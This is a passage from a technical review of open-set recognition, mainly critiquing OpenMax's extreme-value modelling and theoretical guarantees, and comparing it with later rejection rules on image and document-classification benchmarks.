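Replacing OpenMax's Weibull curve with a GEV distribution would require many maxima per class. The usual way to get them is to split the data into blocks and take the largest value from each. *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017) lists this among the difficulties of using a GEV distribution and uses the GPD for its own open-set method. For the class with 1,224 examples, blocks of 50 would produce only 24 maxima, hardly more than the 20 distances in the Weibull fit. It would also discard the second-largest distance in a block, even if that distance exceeded the maximum of every other block.

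Vignotto and Engelke compare an input with individual training examples instead of a class average, so they model the smallest distances rather than the largest. Their GEV classifier finds the distance from each training example to its nearest neighbour, negates these distances, and fits a reversed Weibull distribution to them. This is the right family because negated distances can't exceed zero. The classifier rejects a new input if its nearest training example is improbably far away.

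Their GPD classifier uses the k training examples closest to the input. The estimated shape ξ multiplied by the number of dimensions should be close to −1 if the input lies in a region where training data occur, and close to 0 if it lies outside. A second check rejects inputs that pass the first if the training data around them are too sparse. In both classifiers, the user can set the share of known inputs to reject, for instance 5%. OpenMax's settings have no such direct interpretation.

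In a simulation with three known classes and one well-separated unknown class, the GPD and GEV classifiers had AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.853 for EVM. EVM did worse because it estimates a class's margin from the distance to other known classes. If those are far away, the margin is wide, and an unknown class that is closer falls inside it. OpenMax doesn't have this problem because it fits each class's curve only to that class's examples.

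Vignotto and Engelke also tested on letters described by 16 measurements each, with 15 letters as known classes and up to 11 as unknown, and the GPD classifier did best. On thyroid data, with healthy patients as the known class, it reached an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.897 for the GEV classifier and 0.912 for a one-class SVM. The GPD and SVM figures are somewhat inflated because both come from the best of several settings. These experiments did not include OpenMax or a deep network, so we can't tell from them whether a different curve would improve OpenMax.

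Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, apply the threshold approach to deep networks with a method called SPADE. For each class, SPADE measures the distance from every training example to its k-th nearest neighbour of the same class in one of the network's internal representations, then fits a GPD to the distances above a threshold. Atienza and colleagues rejected the block method because its results depended too much on the number and size of the blocks. At test time, the classifier abstains if the input is too far from the training examples of its predicted class.

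SPADE comes with a guarantee about adversarial images. Suppose someone alters a training image of class c until the network assigns it to class c′. With probability at least 1 − τ (τ here is the allowed error rate, not a shift), either the classifier abstains or the size of the alteration is at least

(A − B)/K

A is a distance that pairs of examples from the two classes exceed with probability 1 − τ. B is the distance at which the classifier starts to abstain. K is an upper limit on how much the network can magnify a change to its input. If A is 5, B is 2 and K is 10, an attacker who avoids abstention must change the input by at least (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. If K is 100, the minimum falls to 0.03. If the classes overlap so much that A is smaller than B, the theory guarantees no protection. Atienza and colleagues ask whether A − B is positive at useful confidence levels.

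The guarantee doesn't extend in the same way to unknown classes. Atienza and colleagues define an out-of-distribution input by its position in the network's representation, so an object the network represents like a dog is not out-of-distribution, whatever it looks like to us. SPADE also rescales every internal representation to length 1 before measuring distances. This discards the original lengths and, by Bendale and Boult's argument against pure cosine distance, leaves an infinite cone of open space around each class.

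### The proof that OpenMax limits open space risk

The second theoretical argument for OpenMax does not depend on which tail distribution is correct. It needs only a score that falls with distance, which is the condition behind the W-SVM. The technical name for a model that meets it is a compact abating probability (CAP) model. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, gives the definition of open space that goes with it:

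O = S_o − ∪ B_r(x_i)

S_o is a very large ball, and B_r(x_i) is a ball of radius r around training example x_i. Open space is everything in S_o that lies farther than r from every training example. The definition does not specify a value for r.

Theorem 1 of the OpenMax paper claims that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" manages open space risk in the space of activation vectors. The proof has three steps:

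1. The Weibull probability F rises with distance, so 1 − ω falls with distance and can serve as the basis of a CAP model.
2. OpenMax is a weighted monotonic transformation of that probability.
3. Two earlier theorems then imply that thresholding limits the risk.

Bendale and Boult (2014) proved the two earlier theorems in *Towards Open World Recognition*. One covers weighted sums of CAP models, with weights between 0 and 1. With a suitable threshold, each model labels only a bounded region. The union of finitely many bounded regions is also bounded, so some threshold brings the risk of the whole sum down to any desired level. The other theorem extends this result to linearly transformed data.

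Step 1 contains the same reversal as the printed weight formula. Using ω instead of 1 − ω seems to fix this for the top-ranked class, where ω equals 1 − F and so falls from 1 towards 0. For lower ranks, ω never reaches 0. With α = 10, the second class always keeps at least 10% of its logit, the tenth keeps at least 90%, and classes outside the top ten keep all of theirs.

Step 2 has a more serious problem because the theorem on sums doesn't cover how OpenMax uses its weights. OpenMax multiplies them by the logits, which change with every input and can be negative or far greater than 1.

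If the α highest logits are all positive, the conclusion still holds at great distances. For an input so far away that F is practically 1 for each of these classes, the score of the unknown class is

v̂_0 = v_1 + ((α − 1)/α)·v_2 + … + (1/α)·v_α

which is greater than v_1, the highest original logit. No known class can have a revised score above v_1, so "unknown" comes first.

With negative logits, the conclusion can fail. The teapot in the four-animal example had logits of 0 for dog, −3 for cat, −4 for horse and −5 for cow. If α is 3 and the teapot is maximally far from the averages, with F = 1 for all three top classes, the full reduction to the dog logit has no effect because that logit is already 0. The logit for the unknown class is two thirds of −3 plus one third of −4, or −3.33. After softmax, "dog" has a probability of 0.68 and "unknown" only 0.02.

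The error gets worse as the input moves farther away. If all four logits drop by another 10, the probability of "dog" is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as they keep dropping. OpenMax therefore labels an unbounded region "dog", including points arbitrarily far from all the training data. The printed version of the weight formula also fails, but for high logits. Even at great distances, an input with a logit of 50 for "dog" and low logits for the other classes keeps the label "dog".

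This counterexample, derived from the formulas, shows that the theorem needs an extra condition, but it doesn't show that real inputs often violate that condition. On ImageNet, the ten highest of 1,000 logits may well be positive for most pictures. With only a few classes, the top α include most of them, so some of their logits are more likely to be negative.

Bendale and Boult had warned in 2014 that their theorems were "not a license" to claim that any algorithm with a rejection rule manages open space risk. They singled out softmax as a problem, and in their experiments a threshold on its probabilities helped little, if at all. OpenMax still ends with a softmax, which turns a revised score of 0 into a confident label in the teapot example.

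Nearest Non-Outlier, which Bendale and Boult proposed in 2014, fits the theorems much better. It doesn't use logits or softmax. Each class's score is proportional to 1 − d/τ, where d is the input's distance to the class average and τ is a maximum distance, and the method rejects an input when no class has a positive score. In a test with 500 known and 500 unknown ImageNet classes, Bendale and Boult report an improvement of almost 74% over the same kind of classifier without rejection.

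Even where the theorems apply, they establish only that a safe threshold exists. Bendale and Boult point out that this threshold might leave the classifier little or no ability to generalise. A classifier could meet the requirement by accepting only near-copies of its training examples. With a looser threshold, some risk remains. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) notes that a model of this kind can still have non-zero probability in open space, so it can accept unknown inputs there.

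The biggest limitation is that the theorem measures risk in the space of activation vectors. Bendale and Boult argue that this is the right space, but a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, and a ten-class network reduces them to ten, so many different pictures must have nearly the same activation vector. If a teapot's vector is close to the average for dogs, it is outside open space as the theorem defines it, and OpenMax can accept the teapot while still satisfying the theorem.

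The theorem on linear transformations doesn't close this gap, because a deep network is not linear. Even for linear transformations, the protection is weak. When three dimensions are flattened into two, a small disc of accepted points corresponds to a long cylinder in the original space. The risk stays finite only because the definition confines everything to the ball S_o. Bendale and Boult note that the risk can grow exponentially with the number of lost dimensions.

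### How a constant added to the logits changes the result

The sign of a logit matters to OpenMax, but it has no meaning to softmax. Suppose we add a constant c to every logit a network produces, for example by changing the constant terms in its last layer. Softmax gives the same probabilities as before, as it did for the dog and the teapot. The class averages also move by c, so v − μ stays the same, and so do the Euclidean distances, the Weibull fits and the weights. (Cosine distances do change, since the added constant alters the angles.) The score of the unknown class becomes

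v̂_0(c) = Σ (v_i + c)(1 − ω_i) = v̂_0 + c · Σ (1 − ω_i)

while the revised score of class j changes by c·ω_j. The gap between "unknown" and class j therefore changes by c · (Σ(1 − ω_i) − ω_j), which is usually not zero.

The picture in the earlier worked example, with a dog logit of 5, was a typical dog for network A and an outlier for network B. With the same weights and different constants, the probability of "unknown" would be:

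| Constant added to every logit | Network A (typical dog) | Network B (outlier) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.985 |
| +5 | 0.06 | above 0.999 |

Subtracting 5 makes the dog logit 0. OpenMax then has no score to remove from the dog class, however far away the picture is, and the two networks give the same answer. In this example, OpenMax can no longer distinguish known from unknown inputs, even though the classifier's ordinary predictions haven't changed. These figures were calculated for an invented example, not taken from a published experiment.

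The effect on typical inputs is small here because α is 3, but it can be large when α is 10. Suppose F is 0.05 for the top class and 0.95 for the other nine. The weights removed add up to about 4.3, so adding 1 to every logit raises the "unknown" score by about 3.4 relative to the top class. Adding 5 would raise it by about 17, enough to make OpenMax reject many typical pictures as well.

Training doesn't determine the constant, because the usual loss function depends only on softmax probabilities. Two networks could produce identical softmax probabilities and still need different OpenMax settings. A convention such as shifting each input's logits to average zero would make networks easier to compare, but it would also affect how readily OpenMax rejects inputs. In the example, that convention lowers the probability of "unknown" for network B's outlier from 0.985 to 0.78. Tuning α, the tail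 size and the threshold on held-out data can partly compensate for an unsuitable constant, which may be why the problem isn't obvious in experiments.

### Assumptions that new data can break

OpenMax also relies on several assumptions about the data, and some that are plausible for ImageNet may not hold elsewhere.

OpenMax represents each class by the average of its activation vectors, which assumes that the vectors form a single cluster. If half the members of a class lie near −5 on some axis and half near +5, their average is 0, where the class has no members. OpenMax would treat an unknown input at 0 as typical of the class, while the real members would all be about 5 away from the average. This could happen with a category such as "sport" that contains both football and chess. The open-space theorem still holds if the radius r is large enough to cover the gap, but OpenMax would still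 fail to reject the unknown input.

In their basic form, the limit theorems assume that examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Ten short clips from one recording are not independent, because they share a speaker, a microphone and background noise. If that recording is unusual, all ten may produce distances among the 20 largest, and the fit will then use far fewer independent observations than it seems to. Sagar and colleagues note that when values come from different distributions, the limit need not belong to any of the three families.

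The fit also assumes that new inputs from the known classes follow the same distribution as the training examples. Networks often fit their training data more closely than new data of the same classes, which would make the training distances too short. F would then be too high for these new inputs, and OpenMax would reject more of them than the fit implies. Fitting the curves to held-out examples could reduce this problem but would leave fewer examples for training.

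OpenMax needs enough correctly classified examples of each class. With only a few, the tail makes up a larger share of the class and the average is unreliable. If the network misclassifies every example of a rare class, OpenMax can't compute an average or fit a Weibull distribution for that class.

The chosen distance has to reflect what makes an input unusual. Euclidean distance counts a deviation of 5 the same in every direction, even if the members of a class vary widely in the "cat" logit and hardly at all in the "cow" logit. Engelke and colleagues explain that no simple family of curves describes extreme values in several dimensions. OpenMax avoids this problem by reducing each activation vector to a single distance, but that distance ignores the direction of the deviation.

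The logits must also carry enough information to distinguish unknown inputs from known ones, which is hardest with very few classes. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs has two logits, and an image of a teapot can easily produce a pair of values typical of a cat or a dog.

Finally, a large distance makes an unknown class likely only if unknown inputs are common enough. The extrapolation problems that Engelke and colleagues review treat even the most extreme inputs as coming from the same distribution as the training data. Likewise, a Weibull fit can show that a dog picture would rarely be this far from the dog average, but not how often a teapot picture would be. Suppose that 1% of known inputs and 50% of unknown inputs lie beyond some distance. If half of all inputs are unknown, about 98% of those beyond that distance are unknown. If only one input in 100 is unknown, the figure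 falls to about 34%, so most of the inputs rejected at that distance would belong to known classes.

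## Image experiments, from the first gains to later comparisons

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a pretrained copy of AlexNet, an image classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They chose it because it was open source and widely used. Its first guess is right for about 57.1% of ordinary validation images (its top-1 accuracy). OpenMax did better than thresholded softmax in this test, but other rules, including one that needs no fitting, have usually done better than OpenMax in later comparisons on stronger networks.

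### The 2016 test on ImageNet

The 80,000 test images included 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs from known classes. Another 15,000 came from 360 unknown classes, which were in the 2010 ImageNet competition but not in the 2012 edition that supplied AlexNet's training data. The remaining 15,000 were fooling images, 15 for each known class. They were made either by adjusting pixels step by step to raise a class's score or by using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the score.

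OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without any rejection. Bendale and Boult give these gains as nearly 4.3% and 12.3%. Both are shares of the 80,000 images, so they are percentage points of accuracy. Combining them with AlexNet's 57.1% gives approximate totals:

| Method | Correct decisions | Share of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
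| AlexNet without rejection | 28,550 | 35.7% |
| Rejecting every image | 30,000 | 37.5% |
| Softmax with its best threshold | 34,950 | 43.7% |
| OpenMax | 38,400 | 48.0% |

The unmodified network did worse than a system that rejects everything, because 30,000 of the test images had no correct label among the classes it knew. OpenMax beat both but still got more than half of the test images wrong. It got 9,847 more images right than the unmodified network, so it must have rejected roughly a third of the 30,000, or more if it also rejected many images from known classes.

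Bendale and Boult report most of their results using an unusual definition of the F-measure, in which accepted unknown and fooling images are the false negatives and wrongly labelled known-class images are the false positives. The definition doesn't make clear how to count validation images that the system rejects, which affects the score. The unmodified AlexNet has about 28,550 true positives, 21,450 false positives and 30,000 false negatives, for an F-measure of 0.53. If a threshold rejected 5,000 validation images, 4,000 of which had the wrong label, and no unknown images, the F-measure would rise to 0.54 with the rejected images left out of the count, or fall to 0.51 with them counted as false positives. Leaving them out means a method can raise its score by rejecting uncertain images from known classes without getting better at catching unknown ones.

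Bendale and Boult also trained a 1-vs-set machine, the slab-shaped classifier from 2013, on AlexNet's logits. It reached an F-measure of 0.407, against 0.595 for OpenMax. The gap is large, but the 1-vs-set machine is a poor baseline here. If the test images and the definition of F-measure were the same, it did worse than AlexNet with no rejection.

### Why real unknown classes were harder than fooling images

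The overall gain combines two quite different tasks: rejecting fooling images and rejecting photographs of unknown objects. Bendale and Boult plot the results for each separately and report that OpenMax is much better at rejecting the fooling images. The totals of 3,450 and 9,847 don't show how much each group contributed. If a system will encounter unfamiliar objects but no fooling images, the gain will probably be smaller than the overall figures suggest.

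One failure involved a photograph of a subway train. "Subway train" was a class in 2010 but not in 2012, and the network had learned "streetcar" instead. Softmax labelled the train a streetcar with a probability of 0.52. OpenMax gave the same wrong label with a higher probability, 0.64.

Unlike a fooling image, the subway train probably raised the logits for streetcars and other large vehicles much as a real streetcar does, so its activation vector fitted the usual pattern. Some of the other missed images came from classes that looked very similar to a known class despite being only distantly related to it.

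Mistakes of this kind depend partly on how the classes are labelled. Many people would accept "streetcar" as nearly right for a subway train, and the error could be tolerable in a photo-sorting program. The same error would matter much more between an edible mushroom and a poisonous one.

OpenMax also made new mistakes on known classes. Softmax correctly identified a police van with a probability of 0.65, but OpenMax labeled it an ambulance. Softmax also correctly identified a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with a probability of 0.999, but OpenMax rejected it as unknown. Bendale and Boult compared the average activation vectors of all 1,000 classes and found that most of OpenMax's misclassifications involved closely related classes.

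### G-OpenMax: training on generated unknown images

OpenMax uses no training examples from unknown classes. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) tried to generate such examples in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*. Their method, G-OpenMax, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, which trains the first to produce convincing images.

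Ge and colleagues' generator takes random noise and a list of class weights. During training, the list has a 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and the generator learns to draw that class. Afterwards, they feed it mixtures, such as 0.6 for the digit 3 and 0.4 for the digit 5, and it draws something with features of both. They keep an image only if an ordinary classifier assigns it to a class other than the one with the largest weight. This removes mixtures that still look like their largest-weight class, but the example above would pass if it simply looked like a 5.

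Ge and colleagues use the remaining images as training data for an extra class. They train a new classifier on the K known classes plus this one, then fit Weibull curves to all K + 1 classes and revise the logits as OpenMax does. The classifier now produces a logit for the unknown class, whereas OpenMax constructs one from the scores it removes from known classes. G-OpenMax requires training a generator and retraining the classifier, so unlike OpenMax, it can't simply be added to a trained network.

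Ge and colleagues tested G-OpenMax on MNIST handwritten digits, with six known and four unknown, and on HASYv2 handwritten symbols, with 60 classes known and 35 unknown. With the best threshold, accuracy on samples from unknown classes was nearly 10 percentage points higher than with OpenMax. When trained on the digits 2 to 7, the generator sometimes produced shapes resembling 8 and 9, which were not in its training data.

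A version with generated images but no Weibull step did about as well as OpenMax on MNIST at one of the tested settings. The extra training class therefore seems to help about as much as the Weibull calculation on this dataset, and the two together did better than either alone.

Ge and colleagues saw no obvious improvement on photographs when they repeated Bendale and Boult's ImageNet experiment. Some of the generated mixtures had unrealistic colours and shapes, and others collapsed into the appearance of a single class. Even on HASYv2, they had trouble training a generator on 60 classes at once and had to use 20 at a time. The method assumes that unknown classes share basic features with the known ones, as an unfamiliar letter shares strokes with familiar letters. ImageNet's classes have much less in common, so mixing two of them, such as a jeep and a lizard, doesn't produce a plausible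 new object.

### MetaMax: modelling the scores of the losing classes

MetaMax fits its Weibull curves to logits, so it doesn't need class averages or distances. In the four-animal network, 1,000 dog pictures would give 3,000 logits for cat, horse and cow, which Lyu calls non-match scores. MetaMax would fit the dog curve to the q highest of these. OpenMax gets only one distance from each picture, so MetaMax has more data to fit, particularly when there are many classes.

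To argue that distances are unnecessary, Lyu plots logits against distances for photographed house numbers. Among pictures of the digit 4, those with a higher logit for 3 also tend to be farther from the average for 4. The logits of the classes the model does not predict therefore contain some of the same information as the distance.

For a new input, MetaMax lowers the logits of the highest-ranked classes except for the first, and adds the amounts removed to get the score of the unknown class. The top class keeps its full score. Lyu tested this with three networks on four datasets: MNIST, SVHN (the house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). In the first three, six classes were known and four unknown. In TinyImageNet, only 20 were known. The F1 scores are averages over five runs, with no spread given:

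| Network | Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | OpenMax | 0.758 | 0.815 | 0.669 | 0.627 |
| DenseNet | MetaMax | 0.813 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.683 |
| ResNet | OpenMax | 0.735 | 0.828 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
| ResNet | MetaMax | 0.801 | 0.854 | 0.696 | 0.669 |
| VGGNet | OpenMax | 0.695 | 0.793 | 0.607 | 0.583 |
| VGGNet | MetaMax | 0.752 | 0.817 | 0.654 | 0.618 |

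MetaMax is ahead in all 12 comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.066, so chance is an unlikely explanation even without knowing the spread. Lyu also reports that OpenMax beats softmax by 0.07 to 0.14, but the softmax classifier apparently had no rejection threshold, since its curve for detecting the unknown class lies on the chance line. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether OpenMax beats MSP.

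It is less clear that the Weibull curves cause MetaMax's gains. Varying q from 2 to 30 kept the F1 score on CIFAR-10 between 0.7109 and 0.7114. Lyu takes this as a sign of robustness, but the curves may have little influence. The published formula contains the same exponential as the printed version of OpenMax, and this exponential is close to 1 for any logit well below the fitted tail. The share that MetaMax removes then depends only on the class's rank. With a curve fitted to a few extreme values out of thousands, most logits of new inputs would fall well below the tail.

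MetaMax also loses some of OpenMax's main strength, its ability to detect fooling images. MetaMax's score for the unknown class cannot exceed the sum of the runner-up classes' positive logits, so it must accept any image with one high logit and all others at or below zero. Many fooling images lower the other classes' logits in this way, which OpenMax can detect. Lyu's experiments did not include fooling images.

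### OpenMax against newer rejection rules

Three later rules are often compared with OpenMax. The simplest rejects an input if its highest logit is too low. In the four-animal example, this rule can separate the dog from the teapot without any fitting, since their highest logits were 5 and 0. It also avoids OpenMax's sensitivity to a constant added to every logit.

PostMax (2024) divides the highest logit by the magnitude of the input's feature vector, the list of numbers from which the network's last layer computes the logits. Its inventors had found that, on large datasets, unknown inputs tend to have feature vectors of larger magnitude than known ones. If the highest logit is 10, a magnitude of 20 gives 0.5 and a magnitude of 40 gives 0.25. PostMax then fits one generalised Pareto distribution, which the threshold theorem supports, to these ratios for all classes together. The distribution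 turns each ratio into a probability but never reverses the order of two inputs, so any improvement in AUROC must come almost entirely from the division rather than from extreme value theory.

GHOST (2025) does without extreme value theory altogether. For each class, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature, then scores an input x as

score = v_top / Σ (|x_d − μ_d| / σ_d)

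where v_top is the highest logit, x_d is the input's value for feature d, and μ_d and σ_d belong to the predicted class. Like OpenMax, GHOST checks how far an input lies from a class average. But a deviation of 5 counts as 1 for a feature whose standard deviation is 5, and as 5 for a feature whose standard deviation is 1. Euclidean distance makes no such adjustment.

van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, compared all of these with MSP and OpenMax on the same trained networks. In the smaller tests, four CIFAR-10 classes are known, and 10 or 50 classes from the related CIFAR-100 collection are unknown. The larger tests, P1 to P3, use ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 network, and the unknown classes become more similar to the known ones from P1 to P3. With ordinary training, the AUROCs in percent were:

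| Rule | CIFAR, 10 unknown | CIFAR, 50 unknown | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.7 ± 0.8 | 91.6 ± 0.6 | 95.3 | 80.1 | 86.4 |
| OpenMax | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 92.7 ± 0.5 | 98.7 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Highest logit | 96.6 ± 0.5 | 94.5 ± 0.4 | 98.5 | 87.8 | 87.7 |
| PostMax | 94.7 ± 0.3 | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 98.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| GHOST | 95.1 ± 0.3 | 91.8 ± 0.4 | 99.1 | 88.9 | 88.6 |

OpenMax beats MSP on four of the five tests and ties with it on P3. The tie fits the streetcar example, since P3 has the unknown classes that most resemble known ones. But the highest logit beats OpenMax on every test except P1, where the two are nearly equal, and its only setting is the threshold.

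The ± figures are standard deviations over five trials with different choices of classes. OpenMax's lead over MSP is about one standard deviation, while the highest logit's lead over OpenMax is about four. All the rules ran on the same network in each trial, so much of the variation is shared, and the differences between rules may vary less than the scores themselves. The ImageNet results include no measure of spread. We can't conclude anything from a gap of 0.1 between PostMax and GHOST on P3, though OpenMax's deficit of more than 4 points on P2 is less likely to be due to chance.

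AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. van den Bergh and colleagues also report the share of known images that a system both accepts and labels correctly when it lets through only 1% of unknown ones:

| Rule | CIFAR, 10 unknown | CIFAR, 50 unknown | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.8 ± 5.1 | 54.2 ± 3.9 | 53.4 | 21.8 | 21.4 |
| OpenMax | 67.8 ± 3.0 | 58.4 ± 3.4 | 65.0 | 24.5 | 20.9 |
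| Highest logit | 72.5 ± 2.7 | 61.1 ± 2.8 | 64.1 | 25.0 | 14.6 |
| PostMax | 64.6 ± 4.3 | 51.8 ± 5.1 | 65.9 | 30.5 | 17.7 |
| GHOST | 28.1 ± 10.2 | 11.6 ± 4.2 | 71.4 | 30.3 | 20.1 |

GHOST is among the best on P1 and P2 but does very poorly on CIFAR, despite its respectable AUROC there. Plain MSP is best on P3. OpenMax is never the best at this setting, but it is never far behind MSP, whereas the highest logit and GHOST sometimes are. The larger tests are hard at this strict threshold, and on P2 and P3, keeping out 99% of unknown images means losing at least two thirds of the known ones.

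There are two reasons for caution about OpenMax's rank in this comparison. First, van den Bergh and colleagues used a variant that compares feature vectors instead of logits, and measures only the cosine distance between them, multiplied by a tuned factor. Without Bendale and Boult's Euclidean term, it can't use the length of the vectors, which the highest logit, PostMax and GHOST all use in some way. The original method might therefore have done better. Second, the comparison shares an author, Manuel Günther, with PostMax and GHOST. Boult, who co-invented OpenMax, is also an author of both. On the other hand, OpenMax had the benefit of tuning for each test, while PostMax and GHOST ran with their recommended settings.

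In the same experiments, van den Bergh and colleagues returned to G-OpenMax's idea of training with an extra class. For some networks, they filled this class with real images from classes that were not among the test's unknowns. These images helped on ImageNet, where generated ones had not. On P2, they raised OpenMax's AUROC from 83.4 to 87.2 and GHOST's from 88.9 to 90.3. Two other methods, which train the network to give the extra images short feature vectors, worked well on CIFAR but often worsened results on the larger tests, because known classes that resembled the extra images got short vectors too. van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that small tests do not predict large-scale results for methods trained on extra images.

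### A comparison on wildlife photographs

In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) test these rules, all invented by other researchers, though they also propose a rival of their own. They trained one classifier on ten groups of African animals and another on 18 groups of Swedish ones. Both used features from BioCLIP 2, a large network already trained on pictures of living things. The unknown classes were African animals, such as zebras, giraffes and impalas, chosen to resemble the known ones.

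| Rule | AUROC, African | AUROC, Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.13 | 91.22 |
| OpenMax | 92.50 | 91.61 |
| PostMax | 94.21 | 80.62 |
| Huo and colleagues' method | 93.41 | 95.35 |

OpenMax is slightly worse than MSP on one dataset and slightly better on the other, but without a measure of spread, neither difference means much. PostMax is the best of the tested rules on African animals but one of the worst on Swedish ones, so its good results on ImageNet don't carry over reliably. This comparison didn't include the highest-logit rule or GHOST.

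On the Swedish data, OpenMax had an ordinary AUROC but would be a poor choice for monitoring rare animals. It correctly identified more of the cattle than MSP did (86% against 79%), but far fewer of the wolves (14% against 67%) and of the combined class of bears and wolverines (41% against 86%). These were the two smallest classes, with about 1,700 images of wolves and 3,600 of bears and wolverines, while cattle had more than 560,000. A class average may be less reliable when examples are few, and a class that contains both bears and wolverines is unlikely to form a single cluster. Huo and colleagues did not test either explanation.

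### Closed-set accuracy and rejection

All these comparisons keep the network fixed and change the rule. The title of a 2022 paper by Vaze, Han and colleagues raised the possibility of improving the network instead: *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* A network with high closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class inputs it labels correctly when it can't reject anything, may also have learned features that distinguish the known classes from everything else. If so, a better network could matter more than a better rule.

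The 2016 test gives some support to this, at least by its own measure. OpenMax's gain of 9,847 correct decisions over plain AlexNet equals 19.7% of the 50,000 known-class images. A network with a top-1 accuracy of 76.8% and no means of rejection would therefore have matched AlexNet with OpenMax in total correct decisions, without rejecting a single unknown image. The result is thus better evidence about accuracy as a measure than about open-set recognition.

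Lyu's F1 scores support the same conclusion. DenseNet with OpenMax beats VGGNet with MetaMax on three of the four datasets, so changing the network can matter as much as replacing OpenMax with its successor, MetaMax. But F1 also depends on labeling known classes correctly, so we can't tell how much of DenseNet's advantage comes from better rejection.

The experiments by van den Bergh and colleagues more cleanly separate the effect of closed-set accuracy from that of the scoring rule. On P2, MSP and GHOST use the same network and make the same class predictions, so both have a closed-set accuracy of 74.0%. MSP's AUROC is 80.1 and GHOST's is 88.9, a difference of 8.8 points that closed-set accuracy can't explain.

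Changing the network had a smaller effect. ARPL, a training method that uses no extra images, raised accuracy on P2 from 74.0% to 75.4%, but AUROC rose by only 0.6 with MSP and not at all with GHOST. On P3, ARPL raised accuracy by 0.8 points, but MSP's AUROC fell by 0.4. These accuracy gains are small, and a much stronger classifier might make more difference. With a different type of network, ARPL trained badly and lost a good deal of accuracy, but the rules that use the length of the feature vector recovered most of the lost AUROC. Evidently, a network can be worse at telling known classes apart and still contain most of the information needed to reject unknown ones.

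Closed-set accuracy matters more when the measure also counts whether labels are correct. Van den Bergh and colleagues therefore also plot the share of known images accepted with the right label against the share of unknown images accepted, and measure the area under that curve. The area cannot exceed the closed-set accuracy. On P1, where the unknown classes are easy to spot, GHOST reaches 77.1 out of a possible 77.4, so only a more accurate network could improve the result noticeably. On P2 it reaches 69.1 out of 74.0, so a better rejection rule could add almost five points. When they trained only on known classes, the gains from training and from the rejection rule were almost independent and added up.

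## Document classification, where the method first met text

Two studies brought OpenMax to text in 2017. Prakhya and colleagues built a document classifier around its Weibull fits and beat earlier text methods when there were few known classes. Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, compared OpenMax with their own method and found that its results were weakest when there were few known classes. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Prakhya and colleagues replaced most of OpenMax's steps after the Weibull fit, while Shu and colleagues kept those steps but used default settings.

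### The documents and the test

Both studies used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from Usenet discussion groups, and a set of Amazon reviews covering 50 types of product, with 1,000 reviews of each type. The task for the reviews is to classify them by product type, not by whether the reviewer liked the product.

Fei and Liu (2016) introduced the test design in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*. They choose a set of classes, train on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them, and test on the full set, treating the left-out classes as a single unknown class. At 100% the task is ordinary closed-set classification. They repeat this with ten random choices of classes and average the macro F1 scores. A quarter of ten classes rounds down to two, so their smallest test has two known classes and eight unknown ones.

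Macro F1 depends heavily on these numbers, so it helps to know what a useless rejection rule would score. Take k known and u unknown classes of equal size. Suppose a classifier labels every known document correctly but never rejects anything, and its mistakes on unknown documents are spread evenly over the known classes. Its macro F1, counting "unknown" as a class, is

k/(k + 1) · 2/(2 + u/k)

A classifier that rejects every document has an F1 of 2u/(2u + k) on the unknown class and 0 on each of the others, so its macro F1 is 2u/((2u + k)(k + 1)).

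| Known classes | Unknown classes | Rejecting nothing | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

These figures follow from the definition of macro F1 and don't come from the papers. Real mistakes are spread unevenly, which would raise the values in the "rejecting nothing" column somewhat, and errors on known classes would lower them.

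### Overlap between document classes

Each message in the 20 newsgroups has one label, but the groups' subjects overlap a good deal. Shu and colleagues nevertheless describe the groups as non-overlapping, and Prakhya and colleagues call them mutually exclusive. UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) lists five groups about computers, including one for IBM PC hardware and one for Mac hardware, and three about atheism, Christianity and religion in general. About 4% of the 20,000 messages in that version appeared in more than one group. Fei and Liu, and Prakhya and colleagues, used a version with 18,828 documents, which may contain fewer of these repeated messages, but removing them would not make the subjects more distinct.

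Prakhya and colleagues note that the activation vectors of similar classes usually overlap. A similar problem occurred with images when AlexNet misclassified a subway train as a streetcar. If a network was trained on the PC hardware group but not the Mac one, a question about a Mac's hard disk may well produce the same pattern of logits as a question about a PC's.

A lower known-class ratio means more unknown documents, including more that resemble a known class. If PC hardware is one of 5 known groups chosen at random from the 20, the Mac group has a 15/19 (79%) chance of being unknown. With 15 known groups, the chance is 5/19 (26%).

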